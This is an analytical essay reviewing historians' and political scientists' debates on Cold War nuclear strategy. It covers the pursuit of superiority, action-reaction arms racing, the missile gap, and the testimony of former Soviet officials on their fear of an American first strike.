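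American war plans changed as well. In 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, and other officials had developed. It called for limited nuclear options as an alternative to one enormous strike. The United States would at first spare Soviet cities and the national leadership, so that Moscow would have a reason to stop and leaders with the authority to do so. Carter's team was much closer to the theory of the nuclear revolution when it took office in 1977, but within about a year it had turned to counterforce. In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which emphasised attacks on Soviet military forces and their command system and called for forces that could keep fighting through a longer war.

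The military's war plans and forces did not always match the civilians' strategy. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who reviewed Green's book in the roundtable introduced by Mahnken, reports that the Strategic Air Command never properly carried out the 1974 directive. When officials saw the details in the 1980s, they found that the planners had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare the cities would have obliterated all of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained in the late 1970s that they lacked the forces for the civilians' new strategy.

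Sagan takes the episode as evidence that the military had more influence than Green allows. Green replies that it supports his case, because the civilians wanted options for fighting a nuclear war while the military clung to a single all-out plan, which is closer to the policy that follows from the theory of the nuclear revolution. Green seems to be right about who wanted counterforce. But Sagan's example means that presidents may not have had the control over nuclear war that they were paying for.

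Historians also disagree about when the United States returned to seeking superiority. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) describes a contest between two schools. One wanted a clear lead and dominated policy until the early 1960s, while the other accepted parity and prevailed for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis. Njolstad thinks the superiority school began to recover in the mid-1970s, helped by a conservative turn in American society, new technology, and growing insecurity about Soviet forces and doctrine. Green's documents suggest that officials were seeking an edge from 1969, during the supposed decade of parity. The two historians may differ partly because they count different things as policy, since a government can publicly accept equal numbers while privately working on accuracy.

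### Was the balance really delicate?

Glaser, who helped build the theory that Green attacks, concedes that the United States may have given Soviet leaders good reason to doubt that they would always be able to retaliate. He accepts that this is inconsistent with the theory as he and others had set it out, and he expects the theory to need revisions, or at least qualifications.

He does not accept that the American force was fragile. Its submarines were safe throughout. Its ICBMs and bombers each had weaknesses, but an attack on either would have given the other warning. Defenders of the theory knew about these problems during the Cold War and recommended keeping several kinds of weapons for that reason. Soviet submarines were most vulnerable while Soviet ICBMs were still very hard to destroy. By the time the ICBM silos were in danger, Moscow had better submarines and was starting to deploy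 mobile missiles. Green agrees that the United States came close to escaping mutual vulnerability but never did.

Glaser also finds the reasoning in the documents "far less strategically sophisticated than we might reasonably hope". American officials often favoured a weapon because it could hit Soviet forces or because the United States had a lead in the technology. They seldom asked how many Soviet weapons would be left, or how Moscow might respond in the ten years it took to deploy the new system. They worried that Soviet counterforce programmes were a sign of bad intentions, even though American programmes were more advanced at the time.

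Green answers that busy leaders decide on one weapon at a time, that the best studies are still secret, and that an open proposal to end the Soviet ability to retaliate would have leaked and Congress would have killed it. These are reasonable explanations for why evidence is missing, but they are not evidence themselves. The records show that leaders wanted an advantage and expected political benefits from it, but not that they had worked out how large an advantage they could get or what it would be good for.

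The two also disagree about why Washington did not try harder for a ban on MIRVs. Glaser thinks the military's opposition was a major reason, and quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, in support. Green finds in the documents that senior officials worried about the pause in testing a ban would have required, because they thought Congress would never allow testing to resume, even if the Soviets cheated. He adds that under Carter the Air Force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets if it could keep the B-1 bomber. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the military was forcing counterforce on reluctant civilians.

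### A straw man?

Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argues that nobody believed the claim Green refutes, that mutual vulnerability takes all the competition out of international politics. According to Perkovich, the theory was advice that nuclear competition should wane once both sides can retaliate, not a prediction that it would. People may still seek superiority for many reasons, and the theory predicts only that they will not find a safe way to attack a nuclear rival. Since no such attack took place, Perkovich concludes that the revolution did not fail. Sagan makes a similar point, and suggests that a better test would be whether counterforce weapons made accidental war more likely.

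Perkovich also points out that Green quotes Jervis selectively. Green quotes him as saying that crises should not be frequent when both sides can retaliate, but omits the next sentence, where Jervis says he expected the crises that did occur to be usually in peripheral areas and started by local actors. That describes much of what happened in the 1970s.

Green has a good reply to the general charge of irrationality. The charge implies that no sensible alternative existed and that something other than good reasons led governments astray, and both claims can be checked against the record. If leaders had a coherent strategy, and neither generals nor contractors forced it on them, then the advice loses some of its authority. Jervis also made a stronger claim than Perkovich's summary suggests. In 1979 he wrote that if one side acquired more than a second-strike force, the other need not respond,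 because its security would not be in danger. Glaser's concession about Soviet forces suggests that this empirical claim was too confident.

Green's evidence shows fairly convincingly that American leaders sought an advantage on purpose. Even so, Perkovich is right that it doesn't establish whether the advantage was worth having. That depends on what the advantage achieved, and Green offers much less evidence about that.

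### Did superiority give leverage?

Matthew Kroenig makes the boldest claim for superiority. His book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. The state that would suffer less in a war can accept a greater risk of one, so it should be able to hold out longer, and its rival should back down. Kroenig thinks several crises support this argument. Preble and Ruiz examine the documents on four of them.

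The United States had a huge nuclear lead in the Cuban crisis of 1962, but it does not seem to have reassured Kennedy. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he told his advisers on the first day. He later said that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, against the views of most of his advisers, and hid the deal so well that even his vice president believed firmness alone had worked. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later called American nuclear superiority essential to the outcome, but he did not know about the deal.

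This refutes the idea that superiority made Kennedy bold. It is weaker evidence about Khrushchev, whose fears matter just as much to Kroenig's theory. Preble and Ruiz describe him as just as anxious as Kennedy for a way out. They also quote a note in which he claimed success because the United States had promised not to invade Cuba, but a leader explaining a retreat to his colleagues would probably say that in any case.

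The border conflict of 1969 supports Kroenig's argument better. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March, Moscow hinted repeatedly that it might destroy China's small nuclear force. In August the director of the CIA disclosed that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such an attack. China agreed to talks in September. Preble and Ruiz object that China conceded no territory and that the talks dragged on for two decades. They conclude that the Soviet Union did not get China to do anything it was not already inclined to do. But they also say that China had resisted talks until then, so the threats do seem to have made it negotiate. They also led Mao and other leaders to flee Beijing in October, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, which increased the risk of an accidental launch.

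The other two cases prove little either way. Kroenig credits superiority with keeping Soviet troops out of the Middle East during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, but Moscow had many other reasons not to fight the United States over Egypt and Syria. Most of the records on the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil are still closed, and neither side reliably knew which had the better arsenal.

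Perkovich adds a case that Green does not discuss. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. The alert had no visible effect. This is evidence about the value of threats more than the value of a lead, since the Soviet ICBM force had nearly caught up with the American one by then.

Statistical evidence also counts against the idea that superiority gives leverage. Preble and Ruiz cite a 2017 study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that nuclear states succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts to coerce non-nuclear opponents, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear states may make harder demands, and because the data omit opponents that give in before anyone makes a threat. But if superiority gave much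 leverage, nuclear states would probably not have the lower success rate.

Preble and Ruiz are less convincing when they generalise. They insist that each crisis was unique and that nobody can derive laws from four of them, yet they conclude that history "consistently shows" superiority to be useless. Their cases support a narrower claim, that nobody has found a crisis in which a nuclear lead clearly won a large concession from another nuclear state.

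### The benefits outside a crisis

Green can accept nearly all of this because his argument is about peacetime. He objects that Glaser, too, concentrates on crises. The question then is whether a lead reassured allies or wore down the rival.

The argument that a nuclear state seeks superiority to reassure its allies is plausible but thinly documented. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, and Europeans had reason to wonder whether it would sacrifice its own cities for theirs. The promise was easier to believe if American counterforce weapons could limit the damage at home. Vipin Narang, another reviewer in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, suspects that this was the most important benefit. But Green found only some direct evidence that officials in the 1970s connected allied confidence with the long-range balance, and European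 governments often cared more about the weapons based in Europe. Preble and Ruiz do not test this argument because they leave allies out of their study.

Competition also strained the Soviet Union. Njolstad notes that Washington turned to expensive new programmes just as Soviet leaders were realising that the arms race was overburdening their economy. He thinks this probably did something to speed the end of the Cold War, but admits that the effect is hard to estimate. The historian Marc Trachtenberg sees a further advantage. If neither side can change the balance, the outcome of a conflict depends on which is readier to risk catastrophe. He thinks the world was probably safer because the balance could be changed, which let money and technology decide more of the outcome.

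Jasen Castillo, who reviewed the book alongside Sagan, found most of Green's history persuasive but worried about its implications. If the United States had become able to reduce Soviet retaliation from total destruction to a few dozen explosions, it would still have had little leverage, since the prospect of losing Washington is enough to make any president cautious. But striking first would have made some difference to the damage, and both sides would have known it. A partial escape from mutual vulnerability might therefore bring most of the danger of superiority with few of the benefits.

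Counterforce need not be destabilising. Sagan points out that American skill at hunting submarines pushed many Soviet boats back towards their own coast, which gave American bombers and command aircraft more warning of an attack. Green agrees in principle but notes that some Soviet submarines kept patrolling close to the United States.

### Does it matter if the motive was fear?

American leaders may have wanted superiority because they were afraid. In that case a security dilemma still existed, but the remedy depends on whether they would have accepted equality.

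A government that arms only because it expects its rival to do so would settle for equal forces. But a government may think equality unsafe, perhaps because it has allies to protect across an ocean. It then seeks advantage even if its aims are purely defensive, and no amount of trust would make it stop.

The American record contains evidence of both fear and the pursuit of advantage. Officials did worry about Soviet doctrine, and Smith reports that Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him he would favour a MIRV ban if it could be verified. But a ban was not a high priority, even though nothing would have done more to protect American silos, which suggests that fear of Soviet weapons was not the main concern. Officials preferred the technologies in which they expected to stay ahead. Schlesinger even told his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect of cruise missiles" was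 that they made verification harder, whereas a government that wanted only to be sure of Soviet restraint would have wanted verification to be easier.

Fiona Cunningham, also in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, argues that the difference also matters for the theory. She suggests that if other states build more weapons only because they fear losing their ability to retaliate, the American refusal to accept vulnerability may be driving nuclear competition elsewhere. For decades China kept a small force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers, much as states should under the theory of the nuclear revolution. Green admits that he cannot explain China's Cold War policy. He also suspects that Washington was more eager than Moscow to escape the stalemate, because American technology gave it a better chance.

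Castillo concludes, and his critics might agree, that Americans who want to avoid another nuclear arms race should look for commitments to give up. He argues that promising to defend partners close to a rival's borders creates the demand for superiority. He guesses that without the American promise to defend Europe, the superpowers would still have competed in nuclear weapons, but much less intensely.

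## Did each side build because the other did?

American leaders could have wanted an advantage and still built weapons mostly in response to Soviet programmes. Action-reaction is the claim that each side's weapons programmes are mainly responses to the other's. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known version in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

McNamara argued that a build-up on either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, "necessarily" triggers a reaction on the other, whatever the two governments intend. Missiles take years to build, so planners have to prepare for what the rival might have by the time their own missiles are ready. He said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". But if both sides build for the worst case, each gives the other a larger force to plan against.

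McNamara used this to explain why the United States had more weapons than it needed. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many, and Washington could not be sure it wouldn't. By 1967 American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. By his own figures, 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

In the same speech, McNamara announced a limited missile defence, officially against China. He said a heavy defence of the whole country would give the Soviets a strong motive to build enough missiles to overcome it, according to the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He had argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

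### The bomber gap and the missile gap

McNamara's argument drew on two American mistakes. In the mid-1950s, analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by 1960. It had fewer than 200, but by then Congress had paid for extra bombers to close the supposed gap.

The missile gap began in August 1957, when Moscow announced a successful ICBM test. The first Sputniks followed within weeks, and American analysts judged that the Soviet programme might be running on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) attributes the long dispute that followed to a lack of information, which lasted until spies, intercepted signals and photographs filled the gaps in late 1961. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long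 Range Attack* (1961) records wide disagreement among the agencies. In September 1961 the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the Office.

| Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
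| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later finding, without the test range | no more than 4 | 105–120 (in October) |

The Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome to build in quantity, and were working on a smaller one. They had put much more effort into medium-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe, and had 250 to 300 launchers for them by September 1961.

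The missile gap supports McNamara's theory less well than it seems to. In December 1962, more than a year after analysts had corrected the error, he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, quotes the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara said he could not risk having too few weapons and also wanted confidence in the American ability to deter. Although the error about existing Soviet missiles had been corrected, he was still guarding against what the Soviets might build next, a worry that better photographs could not have removed.

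### Did Americans usually overestimate?

After the missile gap, many critics of American policy assumed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet plans. Albert Wohlstetter tested this in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers he could find in the defence secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets deployed. He chose these reports over intelligence estimates because secretaries used them to justify their programmes, and because the secretary had said the top of his range was above the highest intelligence figure. If the Pentagon habitually assumed the worst, these forecasts should have been too high.

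Nearly all the forecasts were too low. Wohlstetter reported in a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), that Soviet deployment exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of the 51 cases and the top of the range in 42. On average, the Soviets added at least twice as many missiles as the secretary had expected.

The result depends partly on which forecasts Wohlstetter chose. His sample begins in 1962, just after the largest overestimates. He answered that the missile gap lasted only about three years, while the underestimates went on much longer. He added that even during the gap, Americans underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by about as much as they overestimated ICBMs.

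The 51 forecasts are also not independent of one another. Officials often forecast several years ahead in a single report and revised the figures the following year, and all of the forecasts concern the same Soviet build-up. They show that the Pentagon misjudged this build-up for a decade, but they are weaker evidence about its forecasting in general.

American planners feared more than the number of Soviet missiles and bombers. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon sped up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, partly in case the Soviets built a full-scale missile defence, which they never did. Podvig found that in the late 1970s Americans also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter refuted the claim that the Pentagon always exaggerated, but the Pentagon could still underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would build while overestimating what those missiles could do.

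His more basic objection to action-reaction was that a government that expects a large threat may decide not to respond. McNamara rejected a heavy missile defence of American cities because the Soviet force was growing too large for it to stop. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on air defence in the 1950s partly because early studies assumed that it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s.

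### Was the United States racing at all?

Wohlstetter also argued that there was no race, because the United States was slowing down. In 1974 dollars, its annual budget for strategic forces fell from peaks of over $19 billion between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of its strategic weapons had peaked at two and a half times the 1972 figure. Explosive power exaggerates the effect of big bombs, which waste much of their energy on the area closest to the target, so he also compared the area the weapons could destroy, which had roughly halved since 1960.

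These figures rule out an American spending spiral, but they do not show that the American force was becoming less threatening. Between 1958–60 and 1972 the number of offensive warheads rose by about half, while their average yield fell by more than three quarters. The warheads were also becoming more accurate, and a Soviet planner worried about his silos would have cared more about their number and accuracy than about their yield.

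Much of the saving came from retiring bombers and air defences. American air-defence aircraft and missiles fell from over 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that number in 1972. Wohlstetter warned that action-reaction becomes a "portentous tautology" if a cut counts as a reaction just as much as an increase does. These cuts, for example, could be called a reaction to the Soviets having built so few bombers. Anyone who wants to test the theory has to say beforehand what response to expect.

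Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who later led the American arms-control agency, published the most famous reply to Wohlstetter in 1975. His grandson, also Paul Warnke, describes it in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019). The elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures. He compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other in pursuit of a lead that would be useless even if gained. He thought the United States had responded to early Soviet missile defences with its own defences and MIRVs, and that Moscow was now taking similar steps. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and show further restraint if the Soviets froze their build-up.

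Washington had already tried something a little like Warnke's proposal. It stopped adding ICBMs in the 1960s, which Costlow and colleagues say was partly meant to encourage the Soviets to do the same, but the Soviets built past the American total. This counts against the proposal, though not conclusively. The United States went on to put more warheads on the missiles it had, so Moscow had little reason to see restraint.

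### What classified studies found

Two government-sponsored studies with access to secret records also found no regular pattern. Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe finished one of them in 1973 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Costlow and colleagues report that Ermarth and Wolfe found the interaction slow and occasional, and the responses too varied to fit any general theory.

In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, commissioned a much larger history, covering 1945 to 1972, which Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe completed in 1981. They concluded that neither country had developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other (quoted in Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, 2021). They instead described "complex patterns of mutual influence". Critics of action-reaction often cite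 this conclusion, but the same passage also rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs", so it doesn't support the view that Moscow was following a plan for superiority either.

The evidence from budgets is similar. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute wrote in 1965 that he could see only a vague correlation between changes in American and Soviet military spending. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Colin Gray suggested that people were looking for the reaction in the wrong place. He thought that a large change in the American defence budget would eventually affect the Soviet one, and that Soviet forces would adapt their tactics to particular American weapons, but he saw little sign that one side's major programmes caused the other's. Soviet defence followed five-year plans, so its leaders could not respond quickly even when they wanted to.

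### Why reactions are hard to detect

Researchers usually test statistically whether one side's arms or spending rise after the other's, as Richardson's equations suggest they should. Such a test can wrongly indicate a reaction. Both superpowers learned to build ICBMs at about the same time. If each had built them as soon as its engineers could, the two forces would have grown together even if neither government had paid attention to the other.

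The test can also miss a reaction that did happen. Suppose the United States stops at 1,000 missiles. The Soviet Union has 100, wants to catch up, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year. It adds 180 missiles in the first year and 144 in the second, and after five years it has about 705. All 605 new missiles are a response to the American force. But the United States has added none, so a comparison of yearly increases shows no connection, and the Soviets appear to be exploiting American restraint.

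A catch-up of this kind could explain much of the Soviet build-up of the 1960s, but not all of it. The build-up should then have ended once the Soviets matched the American total, but by 1972 they had over 40 percent more ICBM launchers. To explain the rest as a reaction, one has to argue that Moscow was also making up for other American advantages, such as bombers, submarines or better accuracy.

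A state can also react to a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The forecast of several hundred Soviet launchers explains the American missile programme of the early 1960s much better than the four that existed in 1961. A test of American behaviour therefore has to use what officials believed at the time, including how uncertain they were.

A state sometimes responds to a rival's weapons by building a different kind. Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). The United States then had well over a thousand bombers, so air defence was an obvious response, though the article presents the spending as a sign of how differently Soviet planners thought.

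Records of how governments made their decisions are better evidence than any of these comparisons. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on the needs of their own defence industry. Podvig's findings about the missiles of the 1970s support this conclusion. American weapons therefore seem to have influenced which weapons the Soviets built more than how many.

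### The case against action-reaction

In a 2021 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg and colleagues reject the idea that the United States led an arms race in which others followed. Critics of new American weapons had predicted since the 1960s that building them would start a race and that holding back would lead other countries to hold back. Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence that American restraint had this effect, though in a shorter version three months later they wrote that there was "virtually" none.

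Many of the former officials interviewed quoted Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Another former official, Franklin Miller, pointed out that Moscow did not follow when the United States went back to one warhead on each of its ICBMs.

The authors wrote to defend the current American programme of nuclear modernisation against the charge that it would provoke others. They relied partly on interviews with former American officials, who had reason to think their own programmes were justified. Their evidence on restraint still deserves weight, and it is the strongest part of their case. Brown's remark describes the 1970s fairly well, and by 1979 the Soviets were no longer catching up in ICBMs.

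But the study also says that the United States was trying to preserve deterrence in the face of a massive Soviet build-up. If so, the United States was reacting. The study accepts that the two sides influenced each other, and its evidence counts mainly against the claim that America always moved first.

A defender of action-reaction can therefore still make the narrower claim that Soviet leaders did respond to particular American weapons, and American leaders to Soviet ones. Krepon thinks the pattern was clearest when MIRVs and missile defences were maturing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and again when both sides introduced new intermediate-range missiles about a decade later. He concedes that the superpowers were not always in step. McNamara was wrong to say that a build-up "necessarily" triggers a reaction, and his critics are right that one side's restraint does not guarantee the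 other's.

### China and Russia

The argument has returned because China is rapidly expanding its nuclear forces. Costlow and colleagues think the causes are internal, and attribute the expansion to a decision by China's leader, Xi Jinping. China began to expand its small force only after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent since the fall of the Berlin Wall.

They make a similar argument about Russia. By their figures, in 2023 it had about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, while the United States had about 200 and had not tried to match the Russian total since the end of the Cold War. Each country had around 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but this is little evidence of how they react to each other, because a treaty set the limit.

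Opponents of current American plans blame the United States for more of this. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 2018 report by Bruce Blair, Jessica Sleight and Emma Claire Foley, who argued that surplus American forces give rivals a reason and an excuse to keep unnecessarily large forces.

The size of the American stockpile is a poor test of what China fears. Even after the cuts, it is much larger than China's, and a Chinese planner would want to know how many Chinese missiles would survive an attack and get past American defences. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and China may have responded only when it had the money and technology. Costlow and colleagues reply that the Biden administration showed no interest in larger defences of American territory. Donald Trump ordered such defences in 2025, but the Chinese expansion had begun years earlier.

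Their best point is that anyone who thinks China is reacting has to explain why it waited so long, since a delay of 20 years could fit almost any theory. But Xi may have made his decision because of American weapons, and the records that could show his reasons are closed, so his decision doesn't settle the matter either.

China's future behaviour may be more informative. If it only wants to be sure it can retaliate, it could stop well short of the American total. Costlow and colleagues doubt it will be satisfied even with parity and want the United States to prepare now for a larger Chinese force.

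## What did Soviet and American leaders believe about each other?

Counting missiles cannot show whether a government was afraid or ambitious, so historians have looked for evidence of what leaders said and believed in private. In 2001 Jervis set out what they should find if the Cold War was a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides would have cared most about defending what they had. They would have regretted the conflict and been open to easing it, but worried that the other side might mistake reasonableness for weakness. They would have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety depended on it. When they failed to settle a dispute, it would have been mainly because they feared being exploited, rather than because of the dispute itself.

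### What each side wanted

Soviet leaders do badly on this test. After 1945 Stalin pressed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey, and he approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Jervis accepts that security may explain some of this, and that Stalin passed up other chances, most obviously in Greece. But Stalin held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American reporter that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands. Jervis also thinks Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, in which case American reassurance could have achieved little.

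Stalin's successors were more hopeful about peace, but they did not accept the existing order as permanent. At their Vienna meeting in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev that their ideological rivalry should not affect either country's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop an idea from spreading, and that if the United States treated every advance of Communism as a Soviet attack, conflict was inevitable. In a memorandum that the Soviet leadership adopted in 1967, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko similarly argued that Washington was trying to preserve the status quo and was bound to fail. In most of the Third World conflicts that followed, local movements began the upheavals, but Moscow took advantage of them and welcomed the results.

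American leaders look more like security-seekers. They would gladly have kept the world as it was at the end of the Second World War, since they already had most of what they valued, but they did not believe it would stay that way. Their first official statement of Cold War aims, in 1948, called for reducing Soviet power and influence. State Department planners wrote in 1952 that "one side will gain and the other will decline". The United States therefore tried to weaken the Soviet Union out of fear, which affected Moscow much as an attempt to expand would have.

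Jervis concludes that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems. Where both sides wanted only safety, they faced a deep security dilemma. Trust alone could not have ended it, because one side could not accept what the other needed to feel safe. Historians who look for missed chances to end such a conflict will not find any. Jervis thinks it is no coincidence that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev stopped treating world politics as a class struggle.

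He judges the arms competition less harshly. He finds that after the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides mainly feared falling behind. He thinks more empathy and ingenuity could have brought them closer to agreement on weapons, though the political conflict would have continued.

Jervis holds this view even more strongly about the armies in Europe. Soviet leaders needed a large force to control Eastern Europe, but they deployed more troops than that required and arranged them for attack. Historians have found no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. But Western governments could see only the troops and the doctrine, and had to prepare for the worst. The United States enlarged its nuclear forces partly for this reason, so the Soviet army made the Soviet Union less safe.

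Before the Cuban missile crisis, leaders also misjudged how their precautions would look to the other side. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) draws on newly declassified documents and interviews with officials from both countries. Soviet officials said the American build-up, the American missiles in Turkey and Washington's claims of superiority had made them increasingly insecure. Kennedy had considered all of these prudent defensive measures, and he had enlarged the build-up because Khrushchev was making nuclear threats and claiming a superiority he did not have. Each man was trying to deter the other but gave him a reason to do more. This looks like a spiral, but Khrushchev had also issued an ultimatum over Berlin, so his aims were not purely defensive.

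### The quarrel over Soviet aims

In the 1970s American specialists disagreed over whether Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. Team B was sure they did not, and thought Moscow saw nuclear weapons as a means of coercion. Pipes took the panel's case to the public in a 1977 article called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that Soviet strategists rejected the idea that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, and believed that the better-prepared country could win and survive as a working society.

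Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in the SALT I negotiations, came to almost the opposite view, according to the summary of the dispute in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995). He thought that Soviet political leaders had given up the goal of superiority, and that they and their generals saw mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to avoid nuclear war. On vulnerability, he relied mostly on published Soviet writings and on what Soviet diplomats had told him during the talks.

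Officials with access to secret intelligence disagreed just as much. In the national estimate of December 1976, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that Moscow mainly wanted to avoid falling behind. Air Force intelligence wrote in the same document that the Soviets had made great progress towards general military superiority. In the Carter administration, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, believed that Soviet leaders accepted parity. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought they could not accept it because they believed one side was always moving ahead.

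Hines worked in this field as an army officer and analyst for about nine years. He recalls that people in both camps attacked each other less fiercely than they attacked anyone who called the evidence ambiguous. In the early 1980s he tried to correct a common belief that Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually by pointing to their preparations for fighting a conventional war in Europe. Some decision-makers took him to mean that the Soviets were getting ready to start one, which he did not believe.

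### What the Soviet officials said

In 1990 Hines began to put the disputed questions to the people who knew the answers. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored the work, and the results appeared in a two-volume study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The second volume contains the testimony. Hines also used the interviews for his doctoral thesis, which includes conversations with 22 former Soviet officials and analysts and seven Americans.

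The Soviet witnesses included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, as well as officers of the missile forces, weapons designers and Communist Party officials. General Andrian Danilevich contributed the most. He had spent 26 years on the General Staff and led the group that wrote its main work on strategy. Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could and tried to interview them separately, but many at first would meet a foreigner only in a group. Some took three or four years to trust him.

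The witnesses largely supported Team B's claim that the Soviet Union sought superiority. Danilevich said that it had strived for superiority "just as the U.S." had. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, said that parity became official policy only after 1985.

Soviet leaders wanted superiority because they thought equality too unstable to keep them safe, not for the reason Team B gave. The Soviets estimated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. A state that expects its rival to make such gains will want a lead as a margin of safety, so Soviet leaders sought an advantage even if they were mostly afraid.

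The witnesses contradicted Pipes on victory in a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win such a war even if it struck first. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million people and destroyed 85 percent of Soviet industry. When they then gave him a button to press, his hand trembled and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise until at least 1990. He is the only witness cited for the scene, but his account fits what others said about the leadership's fear of nuclear war.

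Pipes had some grounds for his mistake. Official doctrine still held that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war, and the state had built shelters and stored food for the aftermath. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, often ignored or suppressed studies that reached gloomier conclusions. An American who read the doctrine and saw the shelters in satellite photographs could reasonably suspect that Soviet leaders expected to survive. Hines thinks the Soviets built the shelters because they doubted they could stop an American attack and vainly hoped to live through it.

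### The fear of an American first strike

Virtually all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They pointed to its accurate MIRVed missiles and its refusal to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In the early 1980s it also deployed missiles in Europe that could reach command posts deep inside the Soviet Union with very little warning. Soviet planners all remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941.

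American officials deliberately leaked the gist of Carter's Presidential Directive 59 to strengthen deterrence. They wanted Soviet leaders to know that in a war they would lose what they valued most, including their personal power and their control of Eastern Europe. Soviet officials instead concluded that Washington was planning to kill them in a surprise attack, which added to their fear that the United States would strike first.

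Some of the testimony is less consistent. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the main missile research institute for 30 years, said that the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs by the late 1960s that it did not expect an American attack. Vitalii Kataev, the party adviser, named the American MX missile as an early warning sign from the mid-1960s. Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, but Kataev said Soviet intelligence might have reported the name as early as 1963. Former officials also have an interest in remembering their own weapons as defensive, but these officials made the unflattering admission that they had sought superiority.

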